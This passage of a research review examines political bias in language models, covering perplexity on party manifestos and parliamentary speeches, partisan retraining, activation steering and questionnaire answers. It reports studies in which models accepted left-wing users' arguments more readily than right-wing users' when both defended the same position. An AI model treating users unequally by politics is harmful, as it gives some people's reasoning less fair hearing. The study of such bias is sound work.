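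Chega's manifestos had the highest loss with all ten models. People–Animals–Nature, a small party concerned with animal rights and the environment, had the lowest manifesto loss or tied for it with every model. In the debates, Livre had the highest loss with seven models, Chega with three, and the Left Bloc with none. The Socialists had the lowest debate loss with six models and the Communists with the other four, so radical-left parties were not consistently hard to predict.

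### The European Parliament

The third collection comes from an earlier study of machine translation. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) matched 72,234 sentences from parliamentary speeches with their translations, so each sentence is available in 21 languages. They had the same five instruction-tuned models translate the 23,386 sentences from 2011 in all 420 directions, about 9.8 million translations per model.

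To judge the translations, they used two automatic measures: sBLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with the official one, and COMET, a trained model that estimates quality. Neither measure is comparable across all language pairs, so they again used Borda counts. With eight political groups, the scores run from 0 to 7, and 3.5 is even. The table combines the two studies' results for Llama 3.1 70B, with seats from near the end of the 2009–2014 parliament:

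| Group | Seats | Perplexity (base) | Translation score (tuned, COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 274 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 195 | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 85 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 21.0 | 1.1 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 56 | 21.6 | 4.3 |
| United Left/Nordic Green Left | 35 | 19.7 | 0.3 |
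| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (EFD) | 33 | 17.9 | 3.4 |
| Non-attached members | 30 | 21.7 | 2.4 |

The two largest groups have nearly the same perplexity, although one is on the left and the other on the right. Non-attached members, who belong to no group and include much of the far right, have 23% higher perplexity than the Socialists. The difference is 0.29 bits per token, or 7% of the Socialists' average loss, which is not much more than the variation between German Bible translations. Wording could therefore explain a good part of the gap, though style should average out somewhat in a group with many speakers.

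The EFD, a Eurosceptic group on the right and far right, does not fit the pattern. Its largest members were the UK Independence Party and Italy's Northern League. Nationalist parties had the worst manifesto scores, yet the EFD had the third-lowest perplexity with every base model, behind only the two largest groups. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the models favour the traditional left and right over smaller groups, but do not discuss this exception.

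A few frequent speakers may be responsible, since more than half of the EFD's members came from those two parties. If these speakers kept repeating the same themes in their speeches, the group's text would be easy to predict. The collection identifies every speaker, so a researcher could score each one and check whether a few of them lowered the average.

The Greens and liberals are puzzling in the other direction, because both were established, pro-European groups. One possible reason is that they use more complex language. *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate* (Schoonvelde, Brosius and colleagues, 2019) analysed 381,609 political speeches, mostly from five national parliaments. Culturally liberal parties used longer words and sentences than culturally conservative ones, while a party's economic position made no consistent difference.

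In a later *Expression of Concern* (2022), the journal's editors accepted that the data supported the conclusions but questioned how robust they were. Complexity also explains only some of the perplexities. It fits the EFD's low score and the Greens' high one, but not the high score of the Conservatives and Reformists. If complexity explained perplexity, nationalist manifestos should also be easy to predict, but they were the hardest.

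Differences in subject may affect the scores more than differences in style. Every sentence exists in one original version and 20 translations, so translators wrote about 95% of the text that the models scored. Translation probably removes some of a speaker's style but keeps the subject. A group that spent more time on fisheries law or human rights in a particular country could therefore score differently. Lerner and Yvon checked for effects of subject in their translation study but report no such check for perplexity.

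### Base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning made political text harder to predict. For the Socialists and Democrats, perplexity rose from 17.7 to 20.4 with the largest Llama model and from 36.5 to 157.3 with Gemma. But the order of the groups barely changed. The correlation between the eight groups' perplexities before and after tuning was .99 for the Qwen3 and Llama models and .97 for Gemma. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the unfairness comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it.

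The correlation is good evidence that tuning did not create the pattern. But a correlation can stay high while a gap grows, as it did with Gemma, where the difference between the Socialists and non-attached members rose from 0.31 to 0.42 bits per token. The evidence that the pattern came from pretraining is weaker. Both versions of a model scored the same sentences, so if one group's sentences have higher entropy, both versions will score them as less predictable whatever the pretraining data contained. The agreement between Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama could also come from either the pretraining data or the entropy of the sentences.

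### Perplexity and translation quality

Lerner and Yvon also compared the groups' perplexities with the translation scores from their 2025 study. The rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1, was negative for every model, meaning that groups with higher perplexity tended to get worse translations. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.88 when the models scored the text alone, and from −0.52 to −0.95 when they also had the sentence in the source language, as they would when translating.

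With only eight groups, a rank correlation must be about −0.74 or lower to be significant at the 5% level. When the text is scored alone, only the Qwen3 models reach that threshold. Some groups also fall far from the trend. With Llama 3.1 70B, the liberals had high perplexity but good translations, while the United Left had the worst translations despite a lower perplexity than four other groups.

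Entropy may also partly explain the relationship. If a sentence has many equally good translations, the official one will be hard to predict, and a good machine translation may share few words with it. The sentence would then have a high perplexity and a low sBLEU score, even if the model had translated it well. This is probably not the whole explanation, because COMET depends less on exact wording and usually gave stronger correlations.

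The translation study has more controls than the perplexity study. Lerner and Yvon controlled for the subject of each speech, using the parliamentary committee attached to it as a proxy, and still found a significant effect of political group in 255 to 419 of the 420 language pairs, depending on the model and measure. When they controlled for the politician's original language, the effect was significant in 179 to 419 pairs. They also found little sign that the models had memorised the official translations. Only 0.2% of the larger Qwen3 model's translations matched them exactly.

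But the differences in quality were small. In translations into English by Llama 3.1 70B, the average sBLEU score was 39.8 for the United Left and 41.6 for the Socialists, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Borda counts make the gap look much larger because the same groups came near the bottom in most language pairs. The researchers recommend confirming the results with human judges before anyone acts on them.

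### Party size and exposure

Large parties produce more speeches and attract more news coverage, so models probably train on more text by and about them. This could explain why the two largest groups in the European Parliament score alike despite their different politics. Across all eight groups, the rank correlation between seats and perplexity is −0.60 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. Without the two largest groups it is only −0.09, so size explains almost none of the order of the other six.

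Seats are a poor measure of how much of a party's language a model was trained on. Portugal's Communist Party won only six seats in 2022, but it dates from 1921 and has left a long written record, which could be why its debate speeches are easy to predict. Chega, founded in 2019, had much less time to produce text before developers collected their training data. Many nationalist parties elsewhere are also newer than their social-democratic rivals, so differences in exposure could explain much of the gap between those families, even if the models treat their ideas the same way. People–Animals–Nature is a clear counterexample, with one seat and the lowest loss on manifestos.

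Lerner and Yvon could not test this explanation because they had no access to the training data of the five base models they used. OLMo 2 would be a better choice because its training data is public. A researcher could count how often each party appears in that data and check whether nationalist parties still score worse than social-democratic parties that appear about as often.

### Comparison with the 2022 news result

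The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | 2022 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Many countries, mostly European |
| Text | News articles | Manifestos and speeches |
| Model | RoBERTa after continued pretraining | Left-to-right models |
| Label | Left, centre or right outlet | Party or party family |
| Easiest to predict | Centre and right | Social democrats, and the centre-right in the European Parliament |
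| Hardest to predict | Left | Nationalists and non-attached members |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the labels. Liu and colleagues put Fox News and Breitbart in a single right-wing category, while Lerner and Yvon separate conservatives from nationalists and find a large difference between them. But merging those two families would not reproduce the 2022 result. With the largest Llama model, the two left-wing families average 2.7 and the conservatives and nationalists together average 1.4, so the left would still be easier to predict.

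The country matters because American politics has little weight in the 2026 results. English is only one of the ten languages in the ranking of party families, and the English manifestos come from 49 parties. A social-democratic party with a century of history in a European parliament has little in common with Daily Kos, and the Republican Party is neither small nor new. If lower exposure raises perplexity, it could do so for nationalists in Europe but not for the right in the United States.

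Genre could also change the result, because news articles quote both parties and include agency reports, whereas a manifesto contains only what a party wants to say. The scoring methods also differ, and slogans lower pseudo-perplexity more than they lower ordinary perplexity. The 2026 models had no continued pretraining like that of Random and POLITICS, which used an uneven number of articles per outlet.

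Scoring one set of texts with both kinds of model would show which of these differences matters most. Speeches from the US Congress would work well, and Liu and colleagues already used a set labelled liberal or conservative to test how well POLITICS recognises ideology. If the conservative speeches were easier to predict for both Llama and RoBERTa, the most likely reason for the two studies' different results would be the country. If they were harder for both, it would be the genre. If the two models gave opposite results, the cause would be the scoring method or the training data.

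## What a gap says about a model's political behaviour

The same training text can affect how well a model predicts each side's news, what opinions it states and how it treats each side's supporters. A perplexity gap may therefore accompany partisan opinions and unequal treatment, but it doesn't have to.

### Predicting a view without holding it

A model can learn both sides' language and keep the two apart, using the first sentences of an article to work out which side wrote it. Suppose a left-to-right model has learned one set of probabilities for left-leaning text, $q_L$, and another for right-leaning text, $q_R$. Before it sees any words, it expects left-leaning text 80% of the time. Its probability for a whole article $x$ is then

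$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_L(x) + 0.2\,q_R(x)$$

On a right-leaning article, $q(x)$ is at least $0.2\,q_R(x)$, so the model loses at most $\log_2(1/0.2) = 2.3$ bits compared with $q_R$, which predicts only right-leaning text. For a left-leaning article, the limit is 0.3 bits. The 2-bit difference, spread over 500 tokens, changes perplexity by about 0.3%. If the model gave left-leaning text a prior probability of 99%, the effect would still be under 1%.

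Without a prompt, the same model would write left-leaning text four times out of five. A model can therefore strongly favour one side in what it writes and still show almost no gap in a perplexity test.

Base models take on the voice that a prompt suggests, though real models don't divide language this neatly. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences. The base model continued "The ACLU fights for" in the first person plural, as if the civil-liberties group had written it, and "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank. Its completions also described abortion access as a right and Medicare for All as a disaster, and few American politicians would say both.

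Instruction tuning can apparently change what a model says about politics without much effect on which side's text it predicts best. The tuned version of Llama answered the political openings with neutral descriptions or lists of arguments from several sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports a similar change in stated positions, with tuning raising the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for a Gemma model, from 0% to 11.4% for a Llama model and from 5.1% to 16.2% for a Qwen model. Yet when Lerner and Yvon compared base and tuned models from the same three families, the order of the political groups by perplexity hardly changed.

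### Retraining models on partisan text

Training a model on one side's text should improve its fit to that side, so we can use such training to check whether its opinions move too. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, began by giving the Political Compass Test to 14 models, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-4. The test scores answers from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

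For masked models, the researchers put each proposition before the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and looked at the ten most probable words for the blank. They separately added up the probabilities of positive words, such as "agree", and negative words, such as "disagree". The larger total determined the answer, which counted as strong if the totals differed by more than 0.3. GPT-type models wrote free replies, and a separate program classified these as agreement or disagreement.

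BERT and its relatives scored as more socially conservative than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest that the older models learned more from books and the newer ones more from the web, but they did not test whether this explains the difference. The wording of the fill-in-the-blank sentence could also have contributed. "Agree" fits naturally in the blank whatever the proposition, and Debevc and colleagues point out that a model that agrees with everything can score well away from the centre.

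Feng and colleagues then continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six corpora of left, centre and right text, three from news and three from the discussion site Reddit. The news articles came from the 2022 corpus, so this experiment shows how training on the articles used in the perplexity test can change a model's answers.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. The most striking case was RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03. RoBERTa's average changes were much smaller:

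| Training text | Change in social score | Change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Debevc and colleagues worked out how much each answer counts by submitting hundreds of random sets of answers to the test's website. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. News therefore changed RoBERTa's economic score by less than one fully reversed answer would, and its social score by less than two would. The left-leaning Reddit posts changed the social score by about as much as reversing 13 of the 43 social answers would.

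Further training on any text might cause shifts as small as those from news. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning moved models' scores, but that politically rich and neutral datasets did not produce different shifts. In the 2023 experiment, left and right corpora usually moved models in opposite directions, which is evidence that politics mattered, though this evidence is much more convincing for Reddit than for news.

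Feng and colleagues also trained RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text, but this did not push it towards the extremes of the political compass. They did not report perplexities, so we can't tell from their results whether the versions whose fit to the partisan text improved most also changed their answers most.

### Treatment of people and sources

The same experiment also tested how the retrained models behaved in practical tasks. Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy on hate speech barely differed, but the versions did better on different targets. These are the scores, out of 100, for the two versions trained on news:

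| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Right-leaning news |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 88.81 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 88.68 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 88.91 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 89.62 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.93 |
| White people | 86.22 | 86.35 |

Most of these differences are between one and two points. The overall scores had margins of 0.2 to 0.7 points, and scores for single groups are probably less certain, so the pattern across groups is better evidence than any one row.

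In the misinformation task, the left-leaning versions caught more falsehoods from right-leaning outlets and missed more from outlets such as CNN and The New York Times. The right-leaning versions did the reverse. A model trained on one side's text was therefore more lenient towards that side, which is the link between fit and treatment that a reader worried by the 2022 result might expect. But some of the outlet figures seem to rest on very few articles. For *National Review*, three versions got 90.00% of the misinformation verdicts right and the fourth got 81.82%, which would match 9 out of 10 and 9 out of 11.

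A much larger experiment on current models also found that training text affects how models treat users. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users argued with a model over five turns. Other language models then judged whether the model had accepted the user's argument.

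When users chose their own positions, models were 36.5 percentage points more likely to accept the arguments of left-wing users than those of right-wing users. Much of this difference could come from the models agreeing with the positions themselves. The researchers therefore had users of every orientation defend both sides of each proposition. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it expands the state. With the position held fixed, the difference fell to 13.6 points. The models' opinions are therefore related to how they treat users' arguments, but the models still preferred left-wing reasoning when both users defended the same position.

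The researchers then trained copies of two Qwen3 models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia made by xAI. Both sets covered the same 52,304 subjects. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the left led by 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia, and the right led by 1.2 after training on Grokipedia. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the left led by 8.6 points after Wikipedia and by 0.1 after Grokipedia. Since only the source of the text differed, the text must have caused the change. It may have changed how well the models predicted each side's arguments, or taught them different claims. A direct test would be to measure the perplexity of the users' messages and check whether the models accepted those with lower perplexity more often.

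### The words a model writes

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. Another method is to check whose language the model's own writing resembles. For this, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, took two-word terms from speeches in the US Congress between 2010 and 2022 and selected the 1,000 most characteristic of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. Each model then wrote about 5,200 texts, consisting of policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures.

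To compare a model's use of these terms with each party's, Rozado used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are two sets of term frequencies and $M$ is their average. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no terms in common. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its language is closer to the Democrats'.

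An invented example with one pair of terms shows how this measure can disagree with perplexity. Suppose Democrats say "estate tax" 90% of the time and "death tax" 10%, while Republicans say them 30% and 70% of the time. A model that writes "estate tax" 80% of the time when asked for its own recommendations has divergences of 0.01 from the Democrats and 0.19 from the Republicans, for a score of −0.18. The same model might still give "death" a probability of 70% when the surrounding article is clearly Republican. Its predictions would then match Republican usage exactly, even though its own recommendations use the terms much as Democrats do.

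All 20 conversational models in Rozado's comparison wrote more like Democrats than Republicans. The six base models leaned the same way, but much less. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' bias ratings.

That shows the measure can rank outlets from left to right, but not that a score of zero means politically neutral. Rozado acknowledges that typical Democratic terms, such as "health insurance", may simply be more common in everyday language than Republican ones, such as "fiscal year". A model with no leaning at all could then score as slightly Democratic. A model that Rozado deliberately trained to be right-wing used only slightly more Republican terms than Democratic ones, which is some evidence of this skew. This doubt matters most for the base models, because their lean is so small.

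### A partisan direction inside a model

To adjust its predictions to each side's language, a model needs some internal record of which side is speaking. Tam (2026) looked for one in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B in *The Amplifying Mirror*. Each of the model's 32 layers represents text as lists of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Tam recorded the activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a simple classifier at every layer to tell the parties apart. The classifier scores each tweet with a weighted sum of its activations. The weights define a direction, and the further a tweet lies along it, the more Republican its score.

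At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet lay further along this direction than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets are not about politics, but the gap suggests that the model represents more about party than appears in its answers. If tweets by the same politicians appeared in both the training and test data, the 94% figure could be partly due to recognising individuals.

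Tam also changed the activations along this direction while the model was writing. When pushed one way, the model wrote that Medicare for All would bring "comprehensive health insurance coverage", and when pushed the other way, it wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers". The effect was not always consistent, since the model wrote against repealing Obamacare in both cases. Still, the experiment shows that the direction influences the text and is not just a pattern that a classifier can find.

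This is evidence about how a model represents the two parties' tweets, not how well it predicts them. A model that separates them very well could have the same perplexity on both or predict one party's much better. The direction that separates the tweets also doesn't reveal an opinion. When Tam measured the tuned model's activations on the 84 sentence openings, almost all fell on the Republican side, although the model's replies were balanced. About two-thirds of the average score was a constant that came from the collection of tweets, and much of the rest reflected a formal, list-like style more common in Republican tweets.

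Both of Tam's studies cover one fairly small model. Their results fit the idea that a model can encode how each side talks without favouring either, but larger models may store this information differently.

### How questionnaire answers shift

Questionnaires measure opinion more directly, but their results depend heavily on wording. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 responses from 11 models for *Only a Little to the Left*, using 30 variations of each proposition's wording and the request before it. Answers from the base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when the prompt included "Give your opinion on the provided statement", and strongly right when it included "Please respond to the provided statement".

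The choice of questions also affects the results. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, a right-wing answer on the Political Compass. It also agreed that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, a left-wing answer on the World Values Survey, an established academic questionnaire. Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass made some models, including GPT-3.5, look more biased than the academic survey did.

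Other recent studies found similar effects from language and vocabulary. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the language of the prompt accounted for five times as much of the structured variation in political answers as the choice of model. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) swapped contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while keeping the policy question the same. The swap reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and in 4.2% for three closed ones.

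One would expect those reversals if a model uses words as clues to who is speaking. A partisan term makes that side's continuations more probable, which moves the answer toward that side. For this to happen, the model must have learned which words go with which positions, but it doesn't have to fit one side better than the other. The models shifted in both directions.

A score near the centre is especially hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues designed their tests so that random guessing, or always picking the first option, would average exactly zero on both axes. A model that scores near the centre may therefore hold moderate views or may not be responding to the questions at all. This is a particular problem for base models, which often give incoherent answers.

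### Left-leaning answers and predictable right-leaning news

Despite this instability, tuned models score left of centre more often than expected by chance. When Debevc and colleagues averaged over their 300 combinations of settings, most of their eight models still leaned left and libertarian. In all three open model families that Faulborn and colleagues tested, the base models scored close to zero and their tuned versions scored further left.

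A larger set of questions produced a similar result. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 15,765 real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models' votes generally placed them in the centre or on the centre-left, far from the right-wing conservative parties.

Tam argues that the lean may come from the format. A questionnaire forces a model to agree or disagree, and its forced choices may happen to match left-wing positions even if it would give a balanced answer when free to do so. This could explain part of the result, and it applies to parliamentary votes too. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Rozado also found a left lean in the tuned models' free writing:

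| Measure | Base models | Conversational models |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan terms | Slightly left | Left |
| Policy recommendations | Mostly left, but milder | Left |
| Sentiment towards public figures | Slightly left | Left |
| Three political questionnaires | Near the centre | Left |

None of this contradicts the 2022 finding that right-leaning news was easier to predict. The models in that study had no instruction tuning, and they filled in blanks in existing articles rather than choosing political positions. Slogans, agency reports or more training articles per outlet could make right-leaning news easier to predict without making a model favour right-wing positions. Tuning can also shift a model's answers to the left without making Fox News harder to predict.

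The two studies agree superficially on RoBERTa, the starting point for the 2022 models. Feng and colleagues placed it on the socially conservative side of the compass before any retraining, but the 2022 study did not report whether unmodified RoBERTa had a perplexity gap, so the two results can't be compared.

Qwen3-8B allows a closer comparison, because Lerner and Yvon measured its perplexity on party texts and Elbouanani and colleagues measured how it treated users. The far right did worst in both studies, with nationalist manifestos the hardest to predict and radical-right users the least successful in debates. But conservative manifestos were easier to predict than those of socialist and other left parties, even though the model accepted radical-left users' arguments more often than right-wing users'. The comparison is rough, since one study used mostly European manifestos and the other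 simulated debates in English.

In the newest work to combine a questionnaire with practical tasks, Debevc and colleagues also found no simple relationship between a model's position on the compass and its bias in the tasks. They instructed models to adopt different political roles, then had them detect hate speech and judge sentiment. The roles changed the results, but in hate-speech detection they mattered less than the size of the model or the group being attacked.

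Repeating the 2023 retraining experiment and also measuring perplexity would test all three properties together. A researcher could score each retrained version of RoBERTa on new articles from both sides, then check whether the versions whose perplexity gap changed most also changed most in their answers and errors. Six versions would be too few for a reliable result, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Training more versions, with the share of right-leaning text rising in small steps from none to all, would give a much clearer result.
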